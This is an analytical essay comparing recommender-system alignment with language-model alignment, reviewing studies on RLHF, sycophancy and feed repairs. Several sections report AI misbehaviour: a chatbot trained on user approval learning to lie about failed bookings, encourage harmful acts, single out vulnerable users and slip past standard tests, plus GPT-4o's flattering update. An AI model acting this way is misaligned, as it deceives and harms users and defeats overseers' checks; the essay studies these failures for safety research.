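Reinforcement learning from human feedback is older than most research on recommender alignment. Jan Leike and Shane Legg co-wrote *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) with four others. Leike's work on recommenders came later, in Krueger's 2020 paper on hidden incentives, which he co-wrote. Legg co-wrote that paper's 2019 version. Leike also co-wrote a 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback.

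Most of the others published on recommenders first, and some of them later helped write three broad works on AI alignment. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023) critiques the method, *Foundational challenges in assuring alignment and safety of large language models* (2024) is a survey, and *Full-stack alignment* (2025) calls for richer ways to represent human values.

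| Researcher | Earlier work on recommenders | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Albanie | Manipulative curators (2017) | 2024 survey |
| Ivan Vendrov | The case for recommender alignment (2019) | 2025 paper on values |
| David Krueger | Hidden incentives (2020) | 2023 critique, 2024 survey |
| Tegan Maharaj | Hidden incentives (2020) | 2024 survey |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | What recommenders optimise (2021) | 2023 critique |
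| Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan | Penalties for preference shifts (2022) | 2023 critique |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | User tampering (2023) | 2024 survey, 2025 paper on values |

Each of these three works has more than 30 authors, so the table is better evidence that researchers moved to language models than that their ideas did. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), a smaller collaboration, shows a closer connection. Ashton and Franklin had earlier criticised the penalty for preference shifts because it ignored how people want to change. They wrote the 2025 paper with Carroll, who had helped design that penalty, and Tan Zhi-Xuan.

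### A chatbot trained on its users' approval

The clearest link between the two fields is an experiment that Carroll led with Marcus Williams. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tests what a language model learns when its reward is the approval of the people it talks to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues cite the earlier papers on hidden incentives, preference shifts and user tampering, and point out that their training procedure is standard for recommenders, where developers release a system, collect reactions, retrain it and repeat.

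In RLHF, paid raters usually compare pairs of answers, whereas users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer. Williams and colleagues trained their model with KTO, a method that can learn from these single ratings. KTO makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that got a thumbs-up and less likely to give the kinds that got a thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

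The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users in four settings.

| Setting | Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drug use or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Lie that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
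| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one over three times as large, learned similar behaviour.

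In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly learned sycophancy, telling users what they like to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. The users already wanted approval, so the fault lay in the training target. The advice setting is closer to user tampering, because the model's reply influenced what the user did next, which affected how the user rated the rest of the conversation. Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram shows a longer version of this chain, from a recommendation through a change in the user to a later reward. However, the researchers had set up the simulation so that users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, a setup they call unrealistic.

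Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot would learn to change someone slowly over many conversations.

### How the model singled out vulnerable users

Most people who ask a therapist for help probably don't want encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user, those who gave good ratings for encouragement and those who gave them for sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still advising everyone else properly.

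Suppose that 20 users in 1,000 approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. A model that always gives sound advice gets 980 approvals, and one that always encourages gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart and responds accordingly gets all 1,000. This gains only 20 approvals over always giving sound advice, but it loses none from the other users, so training favours telling the groups apart.

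Such a model is also hard to detect. If it misbehaves with only 2% of users, a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no misbehavior. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared.

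They tried two kinds of remedy. One was to mix in ordinary safety training data, which did little to reduce the harm even when it made up three quarters of the total. But it did improve scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful.

In the other, a second language model read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the first model from lying about successful bookings, but that model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the second model to recognise. In the therapy and politics settings, the second model recognised most of the harmful answers, but training on the borderline ones that got through still taught the behaviour.

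Both remedies came from ordinary practice with language models. Williams and colleagues cite the penalty for preference shifts and the path-specific method of Farquhar and colleagues, but they doubt that any such proposal is enough without unrealistic assumptions. Both methods require estimating how a person would have developed without the system, which is even harder for an open-ended conversation than for a feed.

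### How realistic the simulated users were

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users in this experiment. They explain that repeatedly releasing a model and collecting ratings from real people would have been very expensive and, in settings such as therapy, might have been unethical. They accept that the simulated feedback does not represent real users in general, but argue that it only has to resemble a small minority, since the model learned to target 2% of users.

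This is a good answer to the objection that most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, but the model still needs some sign of which users belong to the minority who would. In the experiments, another language model wrote a background for each user, with hints that the vulnerable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers found that the exact difference did not matter, so a subtler sign would also work. But real conversations may not reveal vulnerability as reliably as scripted ones.

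In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct both simulated the users and was the starting model for the chatbot. The chatbot may therefore have learned habits of the simulated users that real people might not share. The experiment also had plenty of ratings, but judging by Netflix, few real users rate anything. With fewer ratings from vulnerable people, the chatbot would be less likely to learn what they reward.

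The booking setting depends least on odd users, because anyone who can't see that a booking failed might thank the chatbot for making it. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people, published the same year, in which training on human feedback taught language models to persuade evaluators that wrong answers were right. Together these make it plausible that feedback from real users would reward some deception. The 2% result shows what a chatbot can learn from this training method if odd users exist and are recognisable, but it doesn't estimate how many real users a chatbot would manipulate.

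### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it partly on the reactions of real users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

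OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

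A chatbot's reward, like a feed's score, can combine several signals, and as with the parking complaint, changing only the weights can change the outcome. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores 8 + 1 = 9 and the flattering one 6 + 1.8 = 7.8. At a weight of 0.5 they tie at 10.5, and at any higher weight training favours the flattering answer.

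Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, and the results suggested that they liked it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. As with feeds, the same kind of user reaction had helped both to train the model and to approve it, so the A/B test was a poor check on what the training had got wrong.

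The episode is evidence that optimising for approval can go wrong in a deployed product, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than the simulation is. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and the company thought each change might have contributed. Outsiders can't separate these effects. OpenAI also didn't report whether the update changed what any user believed or wanted, so the episode is an example of optimising for the wrong target but provides little evidence about preference shifts.

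The longer account does not mention recommenders, and nothing in it suggests that recommender research helped OpenAI find the fault. The company learned of the problem from early use of the product, although Williams and colleagues had published a warning about thumbs-up data the year before.

### People prefer the flattering answer

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, but sycophancy is common in chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 widely used models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts chosen from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to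 be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a model that supported their actions and half to one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those with the supportive model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers higher and were 13% more willing to use it again.

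The researchers compared a supportive model with a critical one and included no neutral model, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical model making people more apologetic. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people who felt less need to apologise may have been right. "Dependence" in the title refers to people's stated willingness to return after a single conversation.

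Even so, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues reveal a problem that asking users would not solve, because people rated flattering answers higher when asked directly. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, by contrast, people said they did not want more of the political tweets that the ranking had picked for them, so using their answers could have improved the feed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and cite *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* in support. They also name social media as a precedent, but their argument draws mostly on psychology and on tests of language models.

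In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in real use. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the study used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, without showing the text to the researchers. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation had if it could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The idea is related to *Gradual disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by six authors, including Krueger, on how people might lose influence over society to AI.

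The most common severe problem, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some of these, Claude had confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. Other users depended on Claude for ordinary decisions, such as whether to shower or eat first. The study can't show whether Claude made them dependent or whether people who were already struggling turned to it, because it analyzed each conversation separately and didn't follow users over time.

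The result most relevant to training comes from more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when people appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often because they regretted it, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted. This suggests that user ratings can reveal harms once people recognise them, but may favour conversations with harms they don't notice.

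Anthropic's training did not simply reproduce this bias. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which supplies the reward in RLHF. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the replies in general. A preference model trained to favor helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was therefore safer than raw thumbs-up ratings would have been, but it did not correct the problem.

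### Alignment myopia

By November 2026, researchers were explicitly comparing language models with recommenders. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) at Google, which also runs YouTube, argue that training language models on short-term signals repeats a mistake made with recommenders. They use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing on what users prefer now, with too little attention to later consequences.

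They argue that someone rating a single answer can tell whether it saved effort or gave comfort, but can't yet tell whether a year of such answers will weaken their own skills or friendships. Training on these ratings therefore rewards the immediate benefits without accounting for the later harms. One study they cite followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year and found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Some developers also use written principles alongside human ratings, but this only partly helps because they still mostly apply the principles to one answer at a time.

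According to Denton and colleagues, many recommender companies moved from clicks to long-term value, but they usually measured it by whether users stayed or kept coming back, which can also be a sign of addiction. Denton and colleagues warn developers of language models not to treat retention as long-term value in the same way, and they cite Stray and colleagues for the point that most recommenders are still myopic. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o episode with a plan to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would have the same problem if the company inferred satisfaction from continued use.

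*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* reviews other people's research and reports no experiment. It describes training as only one cause of the harms it covers. It also acknowledges that studies lasting months are hard to turn into a training signal, because they are slow and because a person's life changes for many reasons besides a chatbot.

The lessons they draw leave out an important finding from recommender research, that optimizing a system over a longer period gives it a stronger incentive to change its users. A chatbot rewarded for how satisfied people were after a year could earn more reward by making them easier to satisfy. A developer could reduce this risk by using long-term studies to evaluate a model and decide what to change, without using the results as the reward. Even then, a company that repeatedly chose the model with the best results would be selecting for the same effects.

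### When AI agents build the recommender

Language models now also write software, so they may make the choices that engineers make when they build a feed. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a news recommender. The models received 359 labelled articles with made-up view counts, and nearly half of the articles were misinformation. Their program then had to pick and rank 50 articles from a new set of 90.

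The instructions set a limit of 5% misinformation among the recommended articles and a target of at least five million total views. No program could meet both goals, because the 50 most-viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views in total, and 72% of them were misinformation. The agents therefore had to decide how many views to give up for accuracy.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. On average across five models, about a quarter of the articles recommended by the teams' programs were misinformation. That was about 12 percentage points more than for the single agents' programs, or six more articles in a list of 50. The gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. Teams came closest to the single agents when the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system and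 one programmer had the authority to enforce them.

In a similar medical task, much of the gap arose because agents in teams tested the finished program less often and left problems for others to fix. Srinivasan and colleagues saw some of this behaviour in the news task, but it explained little of the gap there.

This experiment involves a recommender but draws little on recommender alignment research, and its reference list includes none of it. The program made a single ranking for no actual readers, so it could not learn from readers' reactions or change the readers. The experiment is about who sets the target. An agent asked to build a feed has to choose how much weight to give each view, just as the company in the parking complaint example chose the weight for comments. The agent's choice may depend on how its operator has organised the work.

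### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model can write a new answer for one person, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. The model can therefore confirm a person's private suspicion even if nobody has ever posted about it.

A chatbot can also target the person it may be influencing more easily than a feed can, because a user may tell it about an illness or a failing marriage that a feed would have to guess from clicks. Williams and colleagues point out that feedback from paid raters is safer in this respect, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users can also push back on a chatbot's influence in a way most feeds don't allow, by asking it for the strongest case against their own views.

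A chatbot that can use tools affects more than what people see. The model in the booking experiment lied about something it had failed to do, and a feed that only ranks posts can't fail in this way. Some Claude users sent messages that Claude had written for them, so its words reached people who had never chosen to use it.

Feed ranking models and language models differ most in how they are trained. A feed's ranking model learns mostly from users' reactions, while a language model learns first from a huge body of text, then from examples of good answers, and then from several kinds of reward. OpenAI lists correctness, safety, agreement with its written rules and whether users like the answer among the things it considers. This gives a developer other signals for restraining sycophancy, and OpenAI could go back to a version of GPT-4o trained without the new reward. But having so many sources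 of training also makes the cause of sycophancy harder to identify. Williams and colleagues note that some of it may come from the original text, in which case removing user ratings would not remove that part.

The feedback loop is also slower for language models. LinkedIn's earlier ranker learned from new records every day, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over nearly a year. With a slower loop, a model has fewer chances to learn from its own effects on users, and the developer has more time to look for those effects before the next round of training.

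## What was learned from fixing live recommenders, and did AI alignment use it?

Companies that run feeds looked for and corrected unwanted effects years before chatbots had many users. Vendrov and Nixon expected AI safety researchers to learn from such work. Language-model developers now use several similar methods, but they seem to have developed most of them independently. The clearest borrowing is a ranking method that rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

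### Classifiers trained on people's labels

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues call the most common repair "values engineering". Someone at the company notices a problem, such as clickbait, and defines it. People label examples, and engineers train a classifier to recognise new ones. The company can then add the classifier's output to the training objective, use it to release only those updates that reduce clickbait, or use it to move individual posts down the ranking.

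With a comment weight of 10, the parking complaint scored 155 and the holiday photograph 110. Suppose a classifier gives the complaint a 60% chance of being hostile and the photograph a 1% chance, and the company subtracts 100 times that probability from each score. The complaint falls to 95 and the photograph to 109, so the photograph ranks above the complaint again.

Facebook and other companies first fought clickbait with simple metrics, such as the ratio of clicks to shares. Classifiers trained on labelled examples worked better, but each new one takes months or years to build. Companies also tackle problems one at a time, often after the problems have become widespread, and engineers fix only the ones they notice. Classifiers for abusive language have also misclassified posts in ways biased by race and gender.

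Language-model developers do much the same when they train a model to score answers for safety and use the scores as part of the reward. Both fields rely on ordinary supervised learning, so they appear to have developed this method independently. Both can also miss problems they don't measure. For example, OpenAI's release tests for the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, so they could not reveal it.

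### Asking people about single posts

A platform can also survey people about a post they have just seen. A small minority of users supply most likes and comments, but a platform can choose the users and posts for a survey at random. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at a 2023 workshop for people from industry and universities said they already used such surveys.

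Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent version. Each day Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answers from the main ranker's existing predictions, and its output becomes another term in the score. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

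The answers are hard to predict. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters. People so readily agree that a video was "worth your time" that the question barely separates good videos from excellent ones. Still, when Facebook used predicted answers to that question to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

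Surveys can also end up serving the goal they were meant to correct. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. The researchers preferred this question to ones about interest or time well spent because it better predicted whether people came back the next day. But someone who can't stop watching videos might truthfully answer "very likely". A company that picks its survey question this way gets a better forecast of retention but may learn little about whether people are glad they came.

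RLHF has the same basic design, though it developed separately. OpenAI could have used random sampling in its GPT-4o update, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it added to the reward came from users who volunteered them. Random sampling would have included people who never rate anything, but it would not have eliminated the flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also preferred flattering responses.

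### Keeping some users on the old version

In a holdout experiment, a company keeps a random group of users on an older version of the feed, sometimes for a year or more, and compares them with everyone else. Long holdouts have produced some of the most useful findings about live recommenders, because their results sometimes contradict those of short tests.

Cunningham and colleagues give two examples. Facebook removed several quality terms, including its penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the holdout group's. In both cases, a manager who trusted the early results would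 have made the wrong decision, even by the company's own commercial standard.

Holdout experiments have been less informative about users' well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and some of whom had gone six months without it. It found no difference in general well-being between the two groups. Ranking changes typically shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so even large experiments tend to miss the effect.

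The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that most platforms do not run holdouts longer than a business quarter. A small service can't spare enough users for a holdout. The institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes requiring platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the results and submit them to an independent audit.

No AI company seems to have published a year-long holdout for a chatbot, although a short A/B test helped persuade OpenAI to release the flattering version of GPT-4o. A holdout is the obvious way to measure the slow effects, such as emotional dependence, that Denton and colleagues warn about. But chatbots have been improving quickly, so people kept on last year's model would be using a noticeably worse product, and many might quit before the year ended.

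### Approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on opposite sides both approve of. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts and other volunteers rate them. X at first went by majority rule, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) recounts, then replaced it with a bridging algorithm. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula:

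predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is large when the two match. The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings. The note's score is i_n, its appeal after allowing for slant.

In an invented example, 80 raters are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and 20 are on the right, with a viewpoint of +1. All are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.4.

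| | Left finds it helpful | Right finds it helpful | All raters | Slant (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 15% | 79% | −0.4 | 0.15 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.30 |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.95 for raters on the left and 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.4 = 0.15 for those on the right, which matches the ratings. Majority rule ranks Note A above Note B because most raters are on the left. Bridging ranks Note B higher, and would even if the left had 8,000 raters.

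Notes can slow the spread of misleading posts once they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note cut the further growth in reposts by 55% on right-leaning posts and 42% on left-leaning ones, and that notes reduced it more when they appeared sooner. However, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one research team first estimated a 61% fall in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with them.

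The main weakness is that raters take time to agree and often never do. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Only about one note in ten is published. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to get enough agreement. The algorithm keeps one-sided notes off the site, but it also leaves many false claims uncorrected on the most divisive subjects. The algorithm also places raters on a single scale. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that two people may share a political position but differ in how far they trust health agencies or the mainstream press. If they agree on a note, the algorithm may not count this as agreement across a divide.

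Li and colleagues, who include Community Notes staff at X, propose applying bridging directly to language models by training one to write notes with the bridging score, i_n, as its reward. A second model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would judge each draft, and the score would be calculated from those predictions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that ordinary reward models, by contrast, fit the opinions of several demographic groups poorly. But Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on the bridging score might learn to write bland notes, or persuasive but false ones that raters would still approve.

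Language models already write Community Notes on X, but *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) stresses that people still decide which ones appear. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which 13% of one model's notes earned "helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes. The model submitted its notes later, which left less time for people to rate them.

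*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to chatbots' answers to political questions. It defines a neutral answer as one that gets the highest approval it can from both sides while keeping the two levels as equal as possible. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Answers with a short paragraph for each side did best. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average, and these answers got less than 10% lower approval than answers that took the rater's side. This is encouraging after the experiments on flattery, though the raters judged a single answer to somebody else's question, not advice about their own quarrel. The work provides a test for chatbots, but developers would still have to decide to train on it.

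### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of repaired feeds began at an AI safety centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In January 2024, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) offered $60,000 in prizes for better ranking algorithms and promised to test the winners on real users, at a cost of about $50,000 each. The organisers chose eight finalists from 21 entries, and eventually tested three entries and two algorithms of their own.

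Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report results for 9,386 people in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Like Piccardi and colleagues, they used a browser extension, but theirs changed Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time and ran for six months around the 2024 US election. The table shows whether each algorithm significantly reduced an index of affective polarisation, which combined warmth towards each party with comfort with having friends in the other party.

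| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Significant reduction? |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | Yes, 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | No |
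| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources across the spectrum | Yes, 0.044 standard deviations |

The planned main analysis pooled all five and found a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations. If attitudes followed a bell curve, that would move someone in the middle past about 1% of others. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own.

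On its own, the result is weak evidence. The researchers had chosen ten outcomes in advance. If none had changed and all were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance threshold. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. The experiment can't show which algorithm is best, because the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance.

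The new feeds also didn't drive people away. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray writes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team doesn't know why. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. A feed that slightly reduces hostility may therefore be a little less enjoyable, and the company would have to choose between its users' enjoyment and a benefit to society.

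The extension could not alter phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling, and writers had no reason to adapt to a few thousand altered feeds. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking. Some of the team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky, a smaller rival to X. These feeds should allow a test under those conditions.

### Letting affected people decide

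Classifiers, surveys and bridging still leave a company to decide what to aim for. *What are you optimizing for?* describes one attempt to share that decision, at a service that matched donated food with volunteers who delivered it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a simple model of their own priorities. The models ranked the options on their behalf, and a Borda count combined the rankings. An option got more points the higher each model ranked it, and the option with the most points won. The new system distributed food more fairly, and the participants also thought it was fairer.

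A local service can identify the people it affects, but the operators of a feed with billions of users can't meet with all of them. When Stray and colleagues drew up a list of human values for recommenders, they consulted about 40 people from organisations in the Partnership on AI. The group was broader than one company's engineers, but hardly a sample of the public. The researchers listed the design of consultation processes among the field's open problems.

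AI alignment has taken up the question mostly through argument. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which calls for aligning institutions along with AI systems, cites the work on what recommenders optimise for and Ashton and Franklin's paper on meta-preferences. These citations show that it drew on recommender research, but some of its authors had worked on recommenders themselves, so they don't show that the ideas had spread far.

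### Telling a feed what you want

Users could also say what they want in words, as Vendrov and Nixon hoped. Platforms have long offered buttons and settings for expressing preferences, but on most platforms only a few per cent of people use any of them. Defaults have a much larger effect than these optional controls. In one Meta test, 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

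Language models let users make richer requests. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) describes Bonsai, which builds a social feed from a user's written description of what they want, and Alexandria, which reorders posts by qualities the user chooses. In Alexandria, a language model estimates how far each post has those qualities, and software on the user's side does the reordering, so the platform does not have to cooperate.

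Reordering can't help if the feed contains nothing suitable, so Sato's own system also searches. For example, someone looking at a recent film might want ten suggestions, half of them from before 1990. The system reads the site's list of related films, opens the page of a promising one, collects the suggestions there and repeats this up to eight times before choosing. In tests on a public dataset, it met this request for 68% of users, while the site's list never did. When the request was for a balance of cheap and expensive household goods, the system met it for 64% of users and the site's list for 16%.

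These tests used simulated websites and 100 users' past records, and measured only whether the list matched the request, so they don't show whether people would write such requests or be happier with the results. The workshop participants had doubted that people who ignore a button would type full sentences.

In this case, language models are helping to fix recommenders, rather than lessons from recommenders helping to improve language models. Chatbots accepted written instructions from the start, but their developers could have learned from feeds that most people never change a setting, so the default behaviour matters more than the options.

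### Why so little crossed over

Much of the explanation is probably that Krueger, Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and other researchers moved to language models, which were also easier to study. Williams and Carroll could train an open model on simulated users, whereas testing one feed on real people cost about $50,000 and required special software. Before browser extensions like the one in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, outsiders depended on companies for most experiments. Cunningham and colleagues had to take much of their public evidence from leaked Facebook documents, and they say much industry practice remains private.

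Some safety researchers also doubt that lessons from feeds apply to the dangers that worry them most. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three meanings of "AI alignment": doing assigned tasks reliably, avoiding harm to society, and preventing AI systems from taking control. They place addictive or polarising recommenders under harm to society. People worried about a takeover fear a capable system that hides its goals until it can no longer be stopped, and a better survey question or a year-long holdout would not obviously expose such a system. Jha and colleagues also suggest separate conferences and reviewer pools for the different meanings, which would make researchers even less likely to borrow lessons from recommenders.

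Commercial incentives work against the slower methods. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that companies often tie employees' performance reviews to engagement. A team judged on this quarter's figures gains little from an experiment whose results arrive next year. Chatbot companies that compete for users presumably face a similar temptation, though no one has measured it.

Separate journals and funders may have contributed to the divide between the two fields, but the evidence is thin. Meta's survey paper appeared at a social media conference, while the paper by Jha and colleagues appeared at a machine learning conference. But some people were clearly able to work across the divide. An AI safety centre hosted the Challenge, Google's Jigsaw unit provided part of the funding, and Hadfield-Menell was one of the authors.

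### Was much neglected?

A sceptic could say that the repairs to recommenders were ordinary product management and that AI alignment missed very little. Language-model researchers already knew how to train classifiers and collect human judgements, and the effects of better feeds on attitudes are tiny. In Lawfare, writers who have long worked in and studied large platforms reject the idea that companies care only about engagement, since a company that wants to last has to keep its service healthy.

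The sceptic is mostly right about classifiers and surveys. Meta's survey model also fits Vendrov and Nixon's forecast that companies would adopt better methods once these proved profitable. Such adoption required no help from AI safety. The objection is weaker for holdouts and bridging. Holdouts showed that a change can look good for a month and bad after two years. That finding does not depend on anyone's political attitudes, and it is directly relevant to how a chatbot company should test an update. RLHF did not already provide bridging, because a reward model trained on pooled judgements can learn the majority's taste.

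### What recommender engineers took up

Alignment research's warnings about user tampering seem to have had little influence on recommender engineering. *Retentive Relevance* reviews earlier research on surveys, retention and new users. Its review lists reinforcement learning for long-term reward as a recent advance, but mentions neither user tampering nor preference shifts. This is only one paper, but no platform seems to have published a search for tampering either. Engineers may still discuss the risk internally.

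They also have a reasonable excuse, since the warnings came from simulations and nobody has shown that a deployed feed tampers with its users. But Bakhshi and colleagues were looking for a signal that predicts whether people return, and engineers elsewhere already train recommenders to maximise retention directly. If a recommender can make people more likely to return by changing what they like, the change would count as an improvement under both approaches.

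## Do deployed recommenders count as evidence for arguments about alignment failure?

No one has proven a case of user tampering, which is also a problem for AI safety writers who cite feeds as an early alignment failure. How much of a problem it is depends on which argument they are making, because "early alignment failure" can refer to at least four, and a fact about feeds can support one without being relevant to the others.

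| Argument | Premises | What recommenders would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Developers train systems on something measurable that only partly tracks what they want, and stronger optimisation widens the gap | Pushing a feed harder towards its target leaves people worse off |
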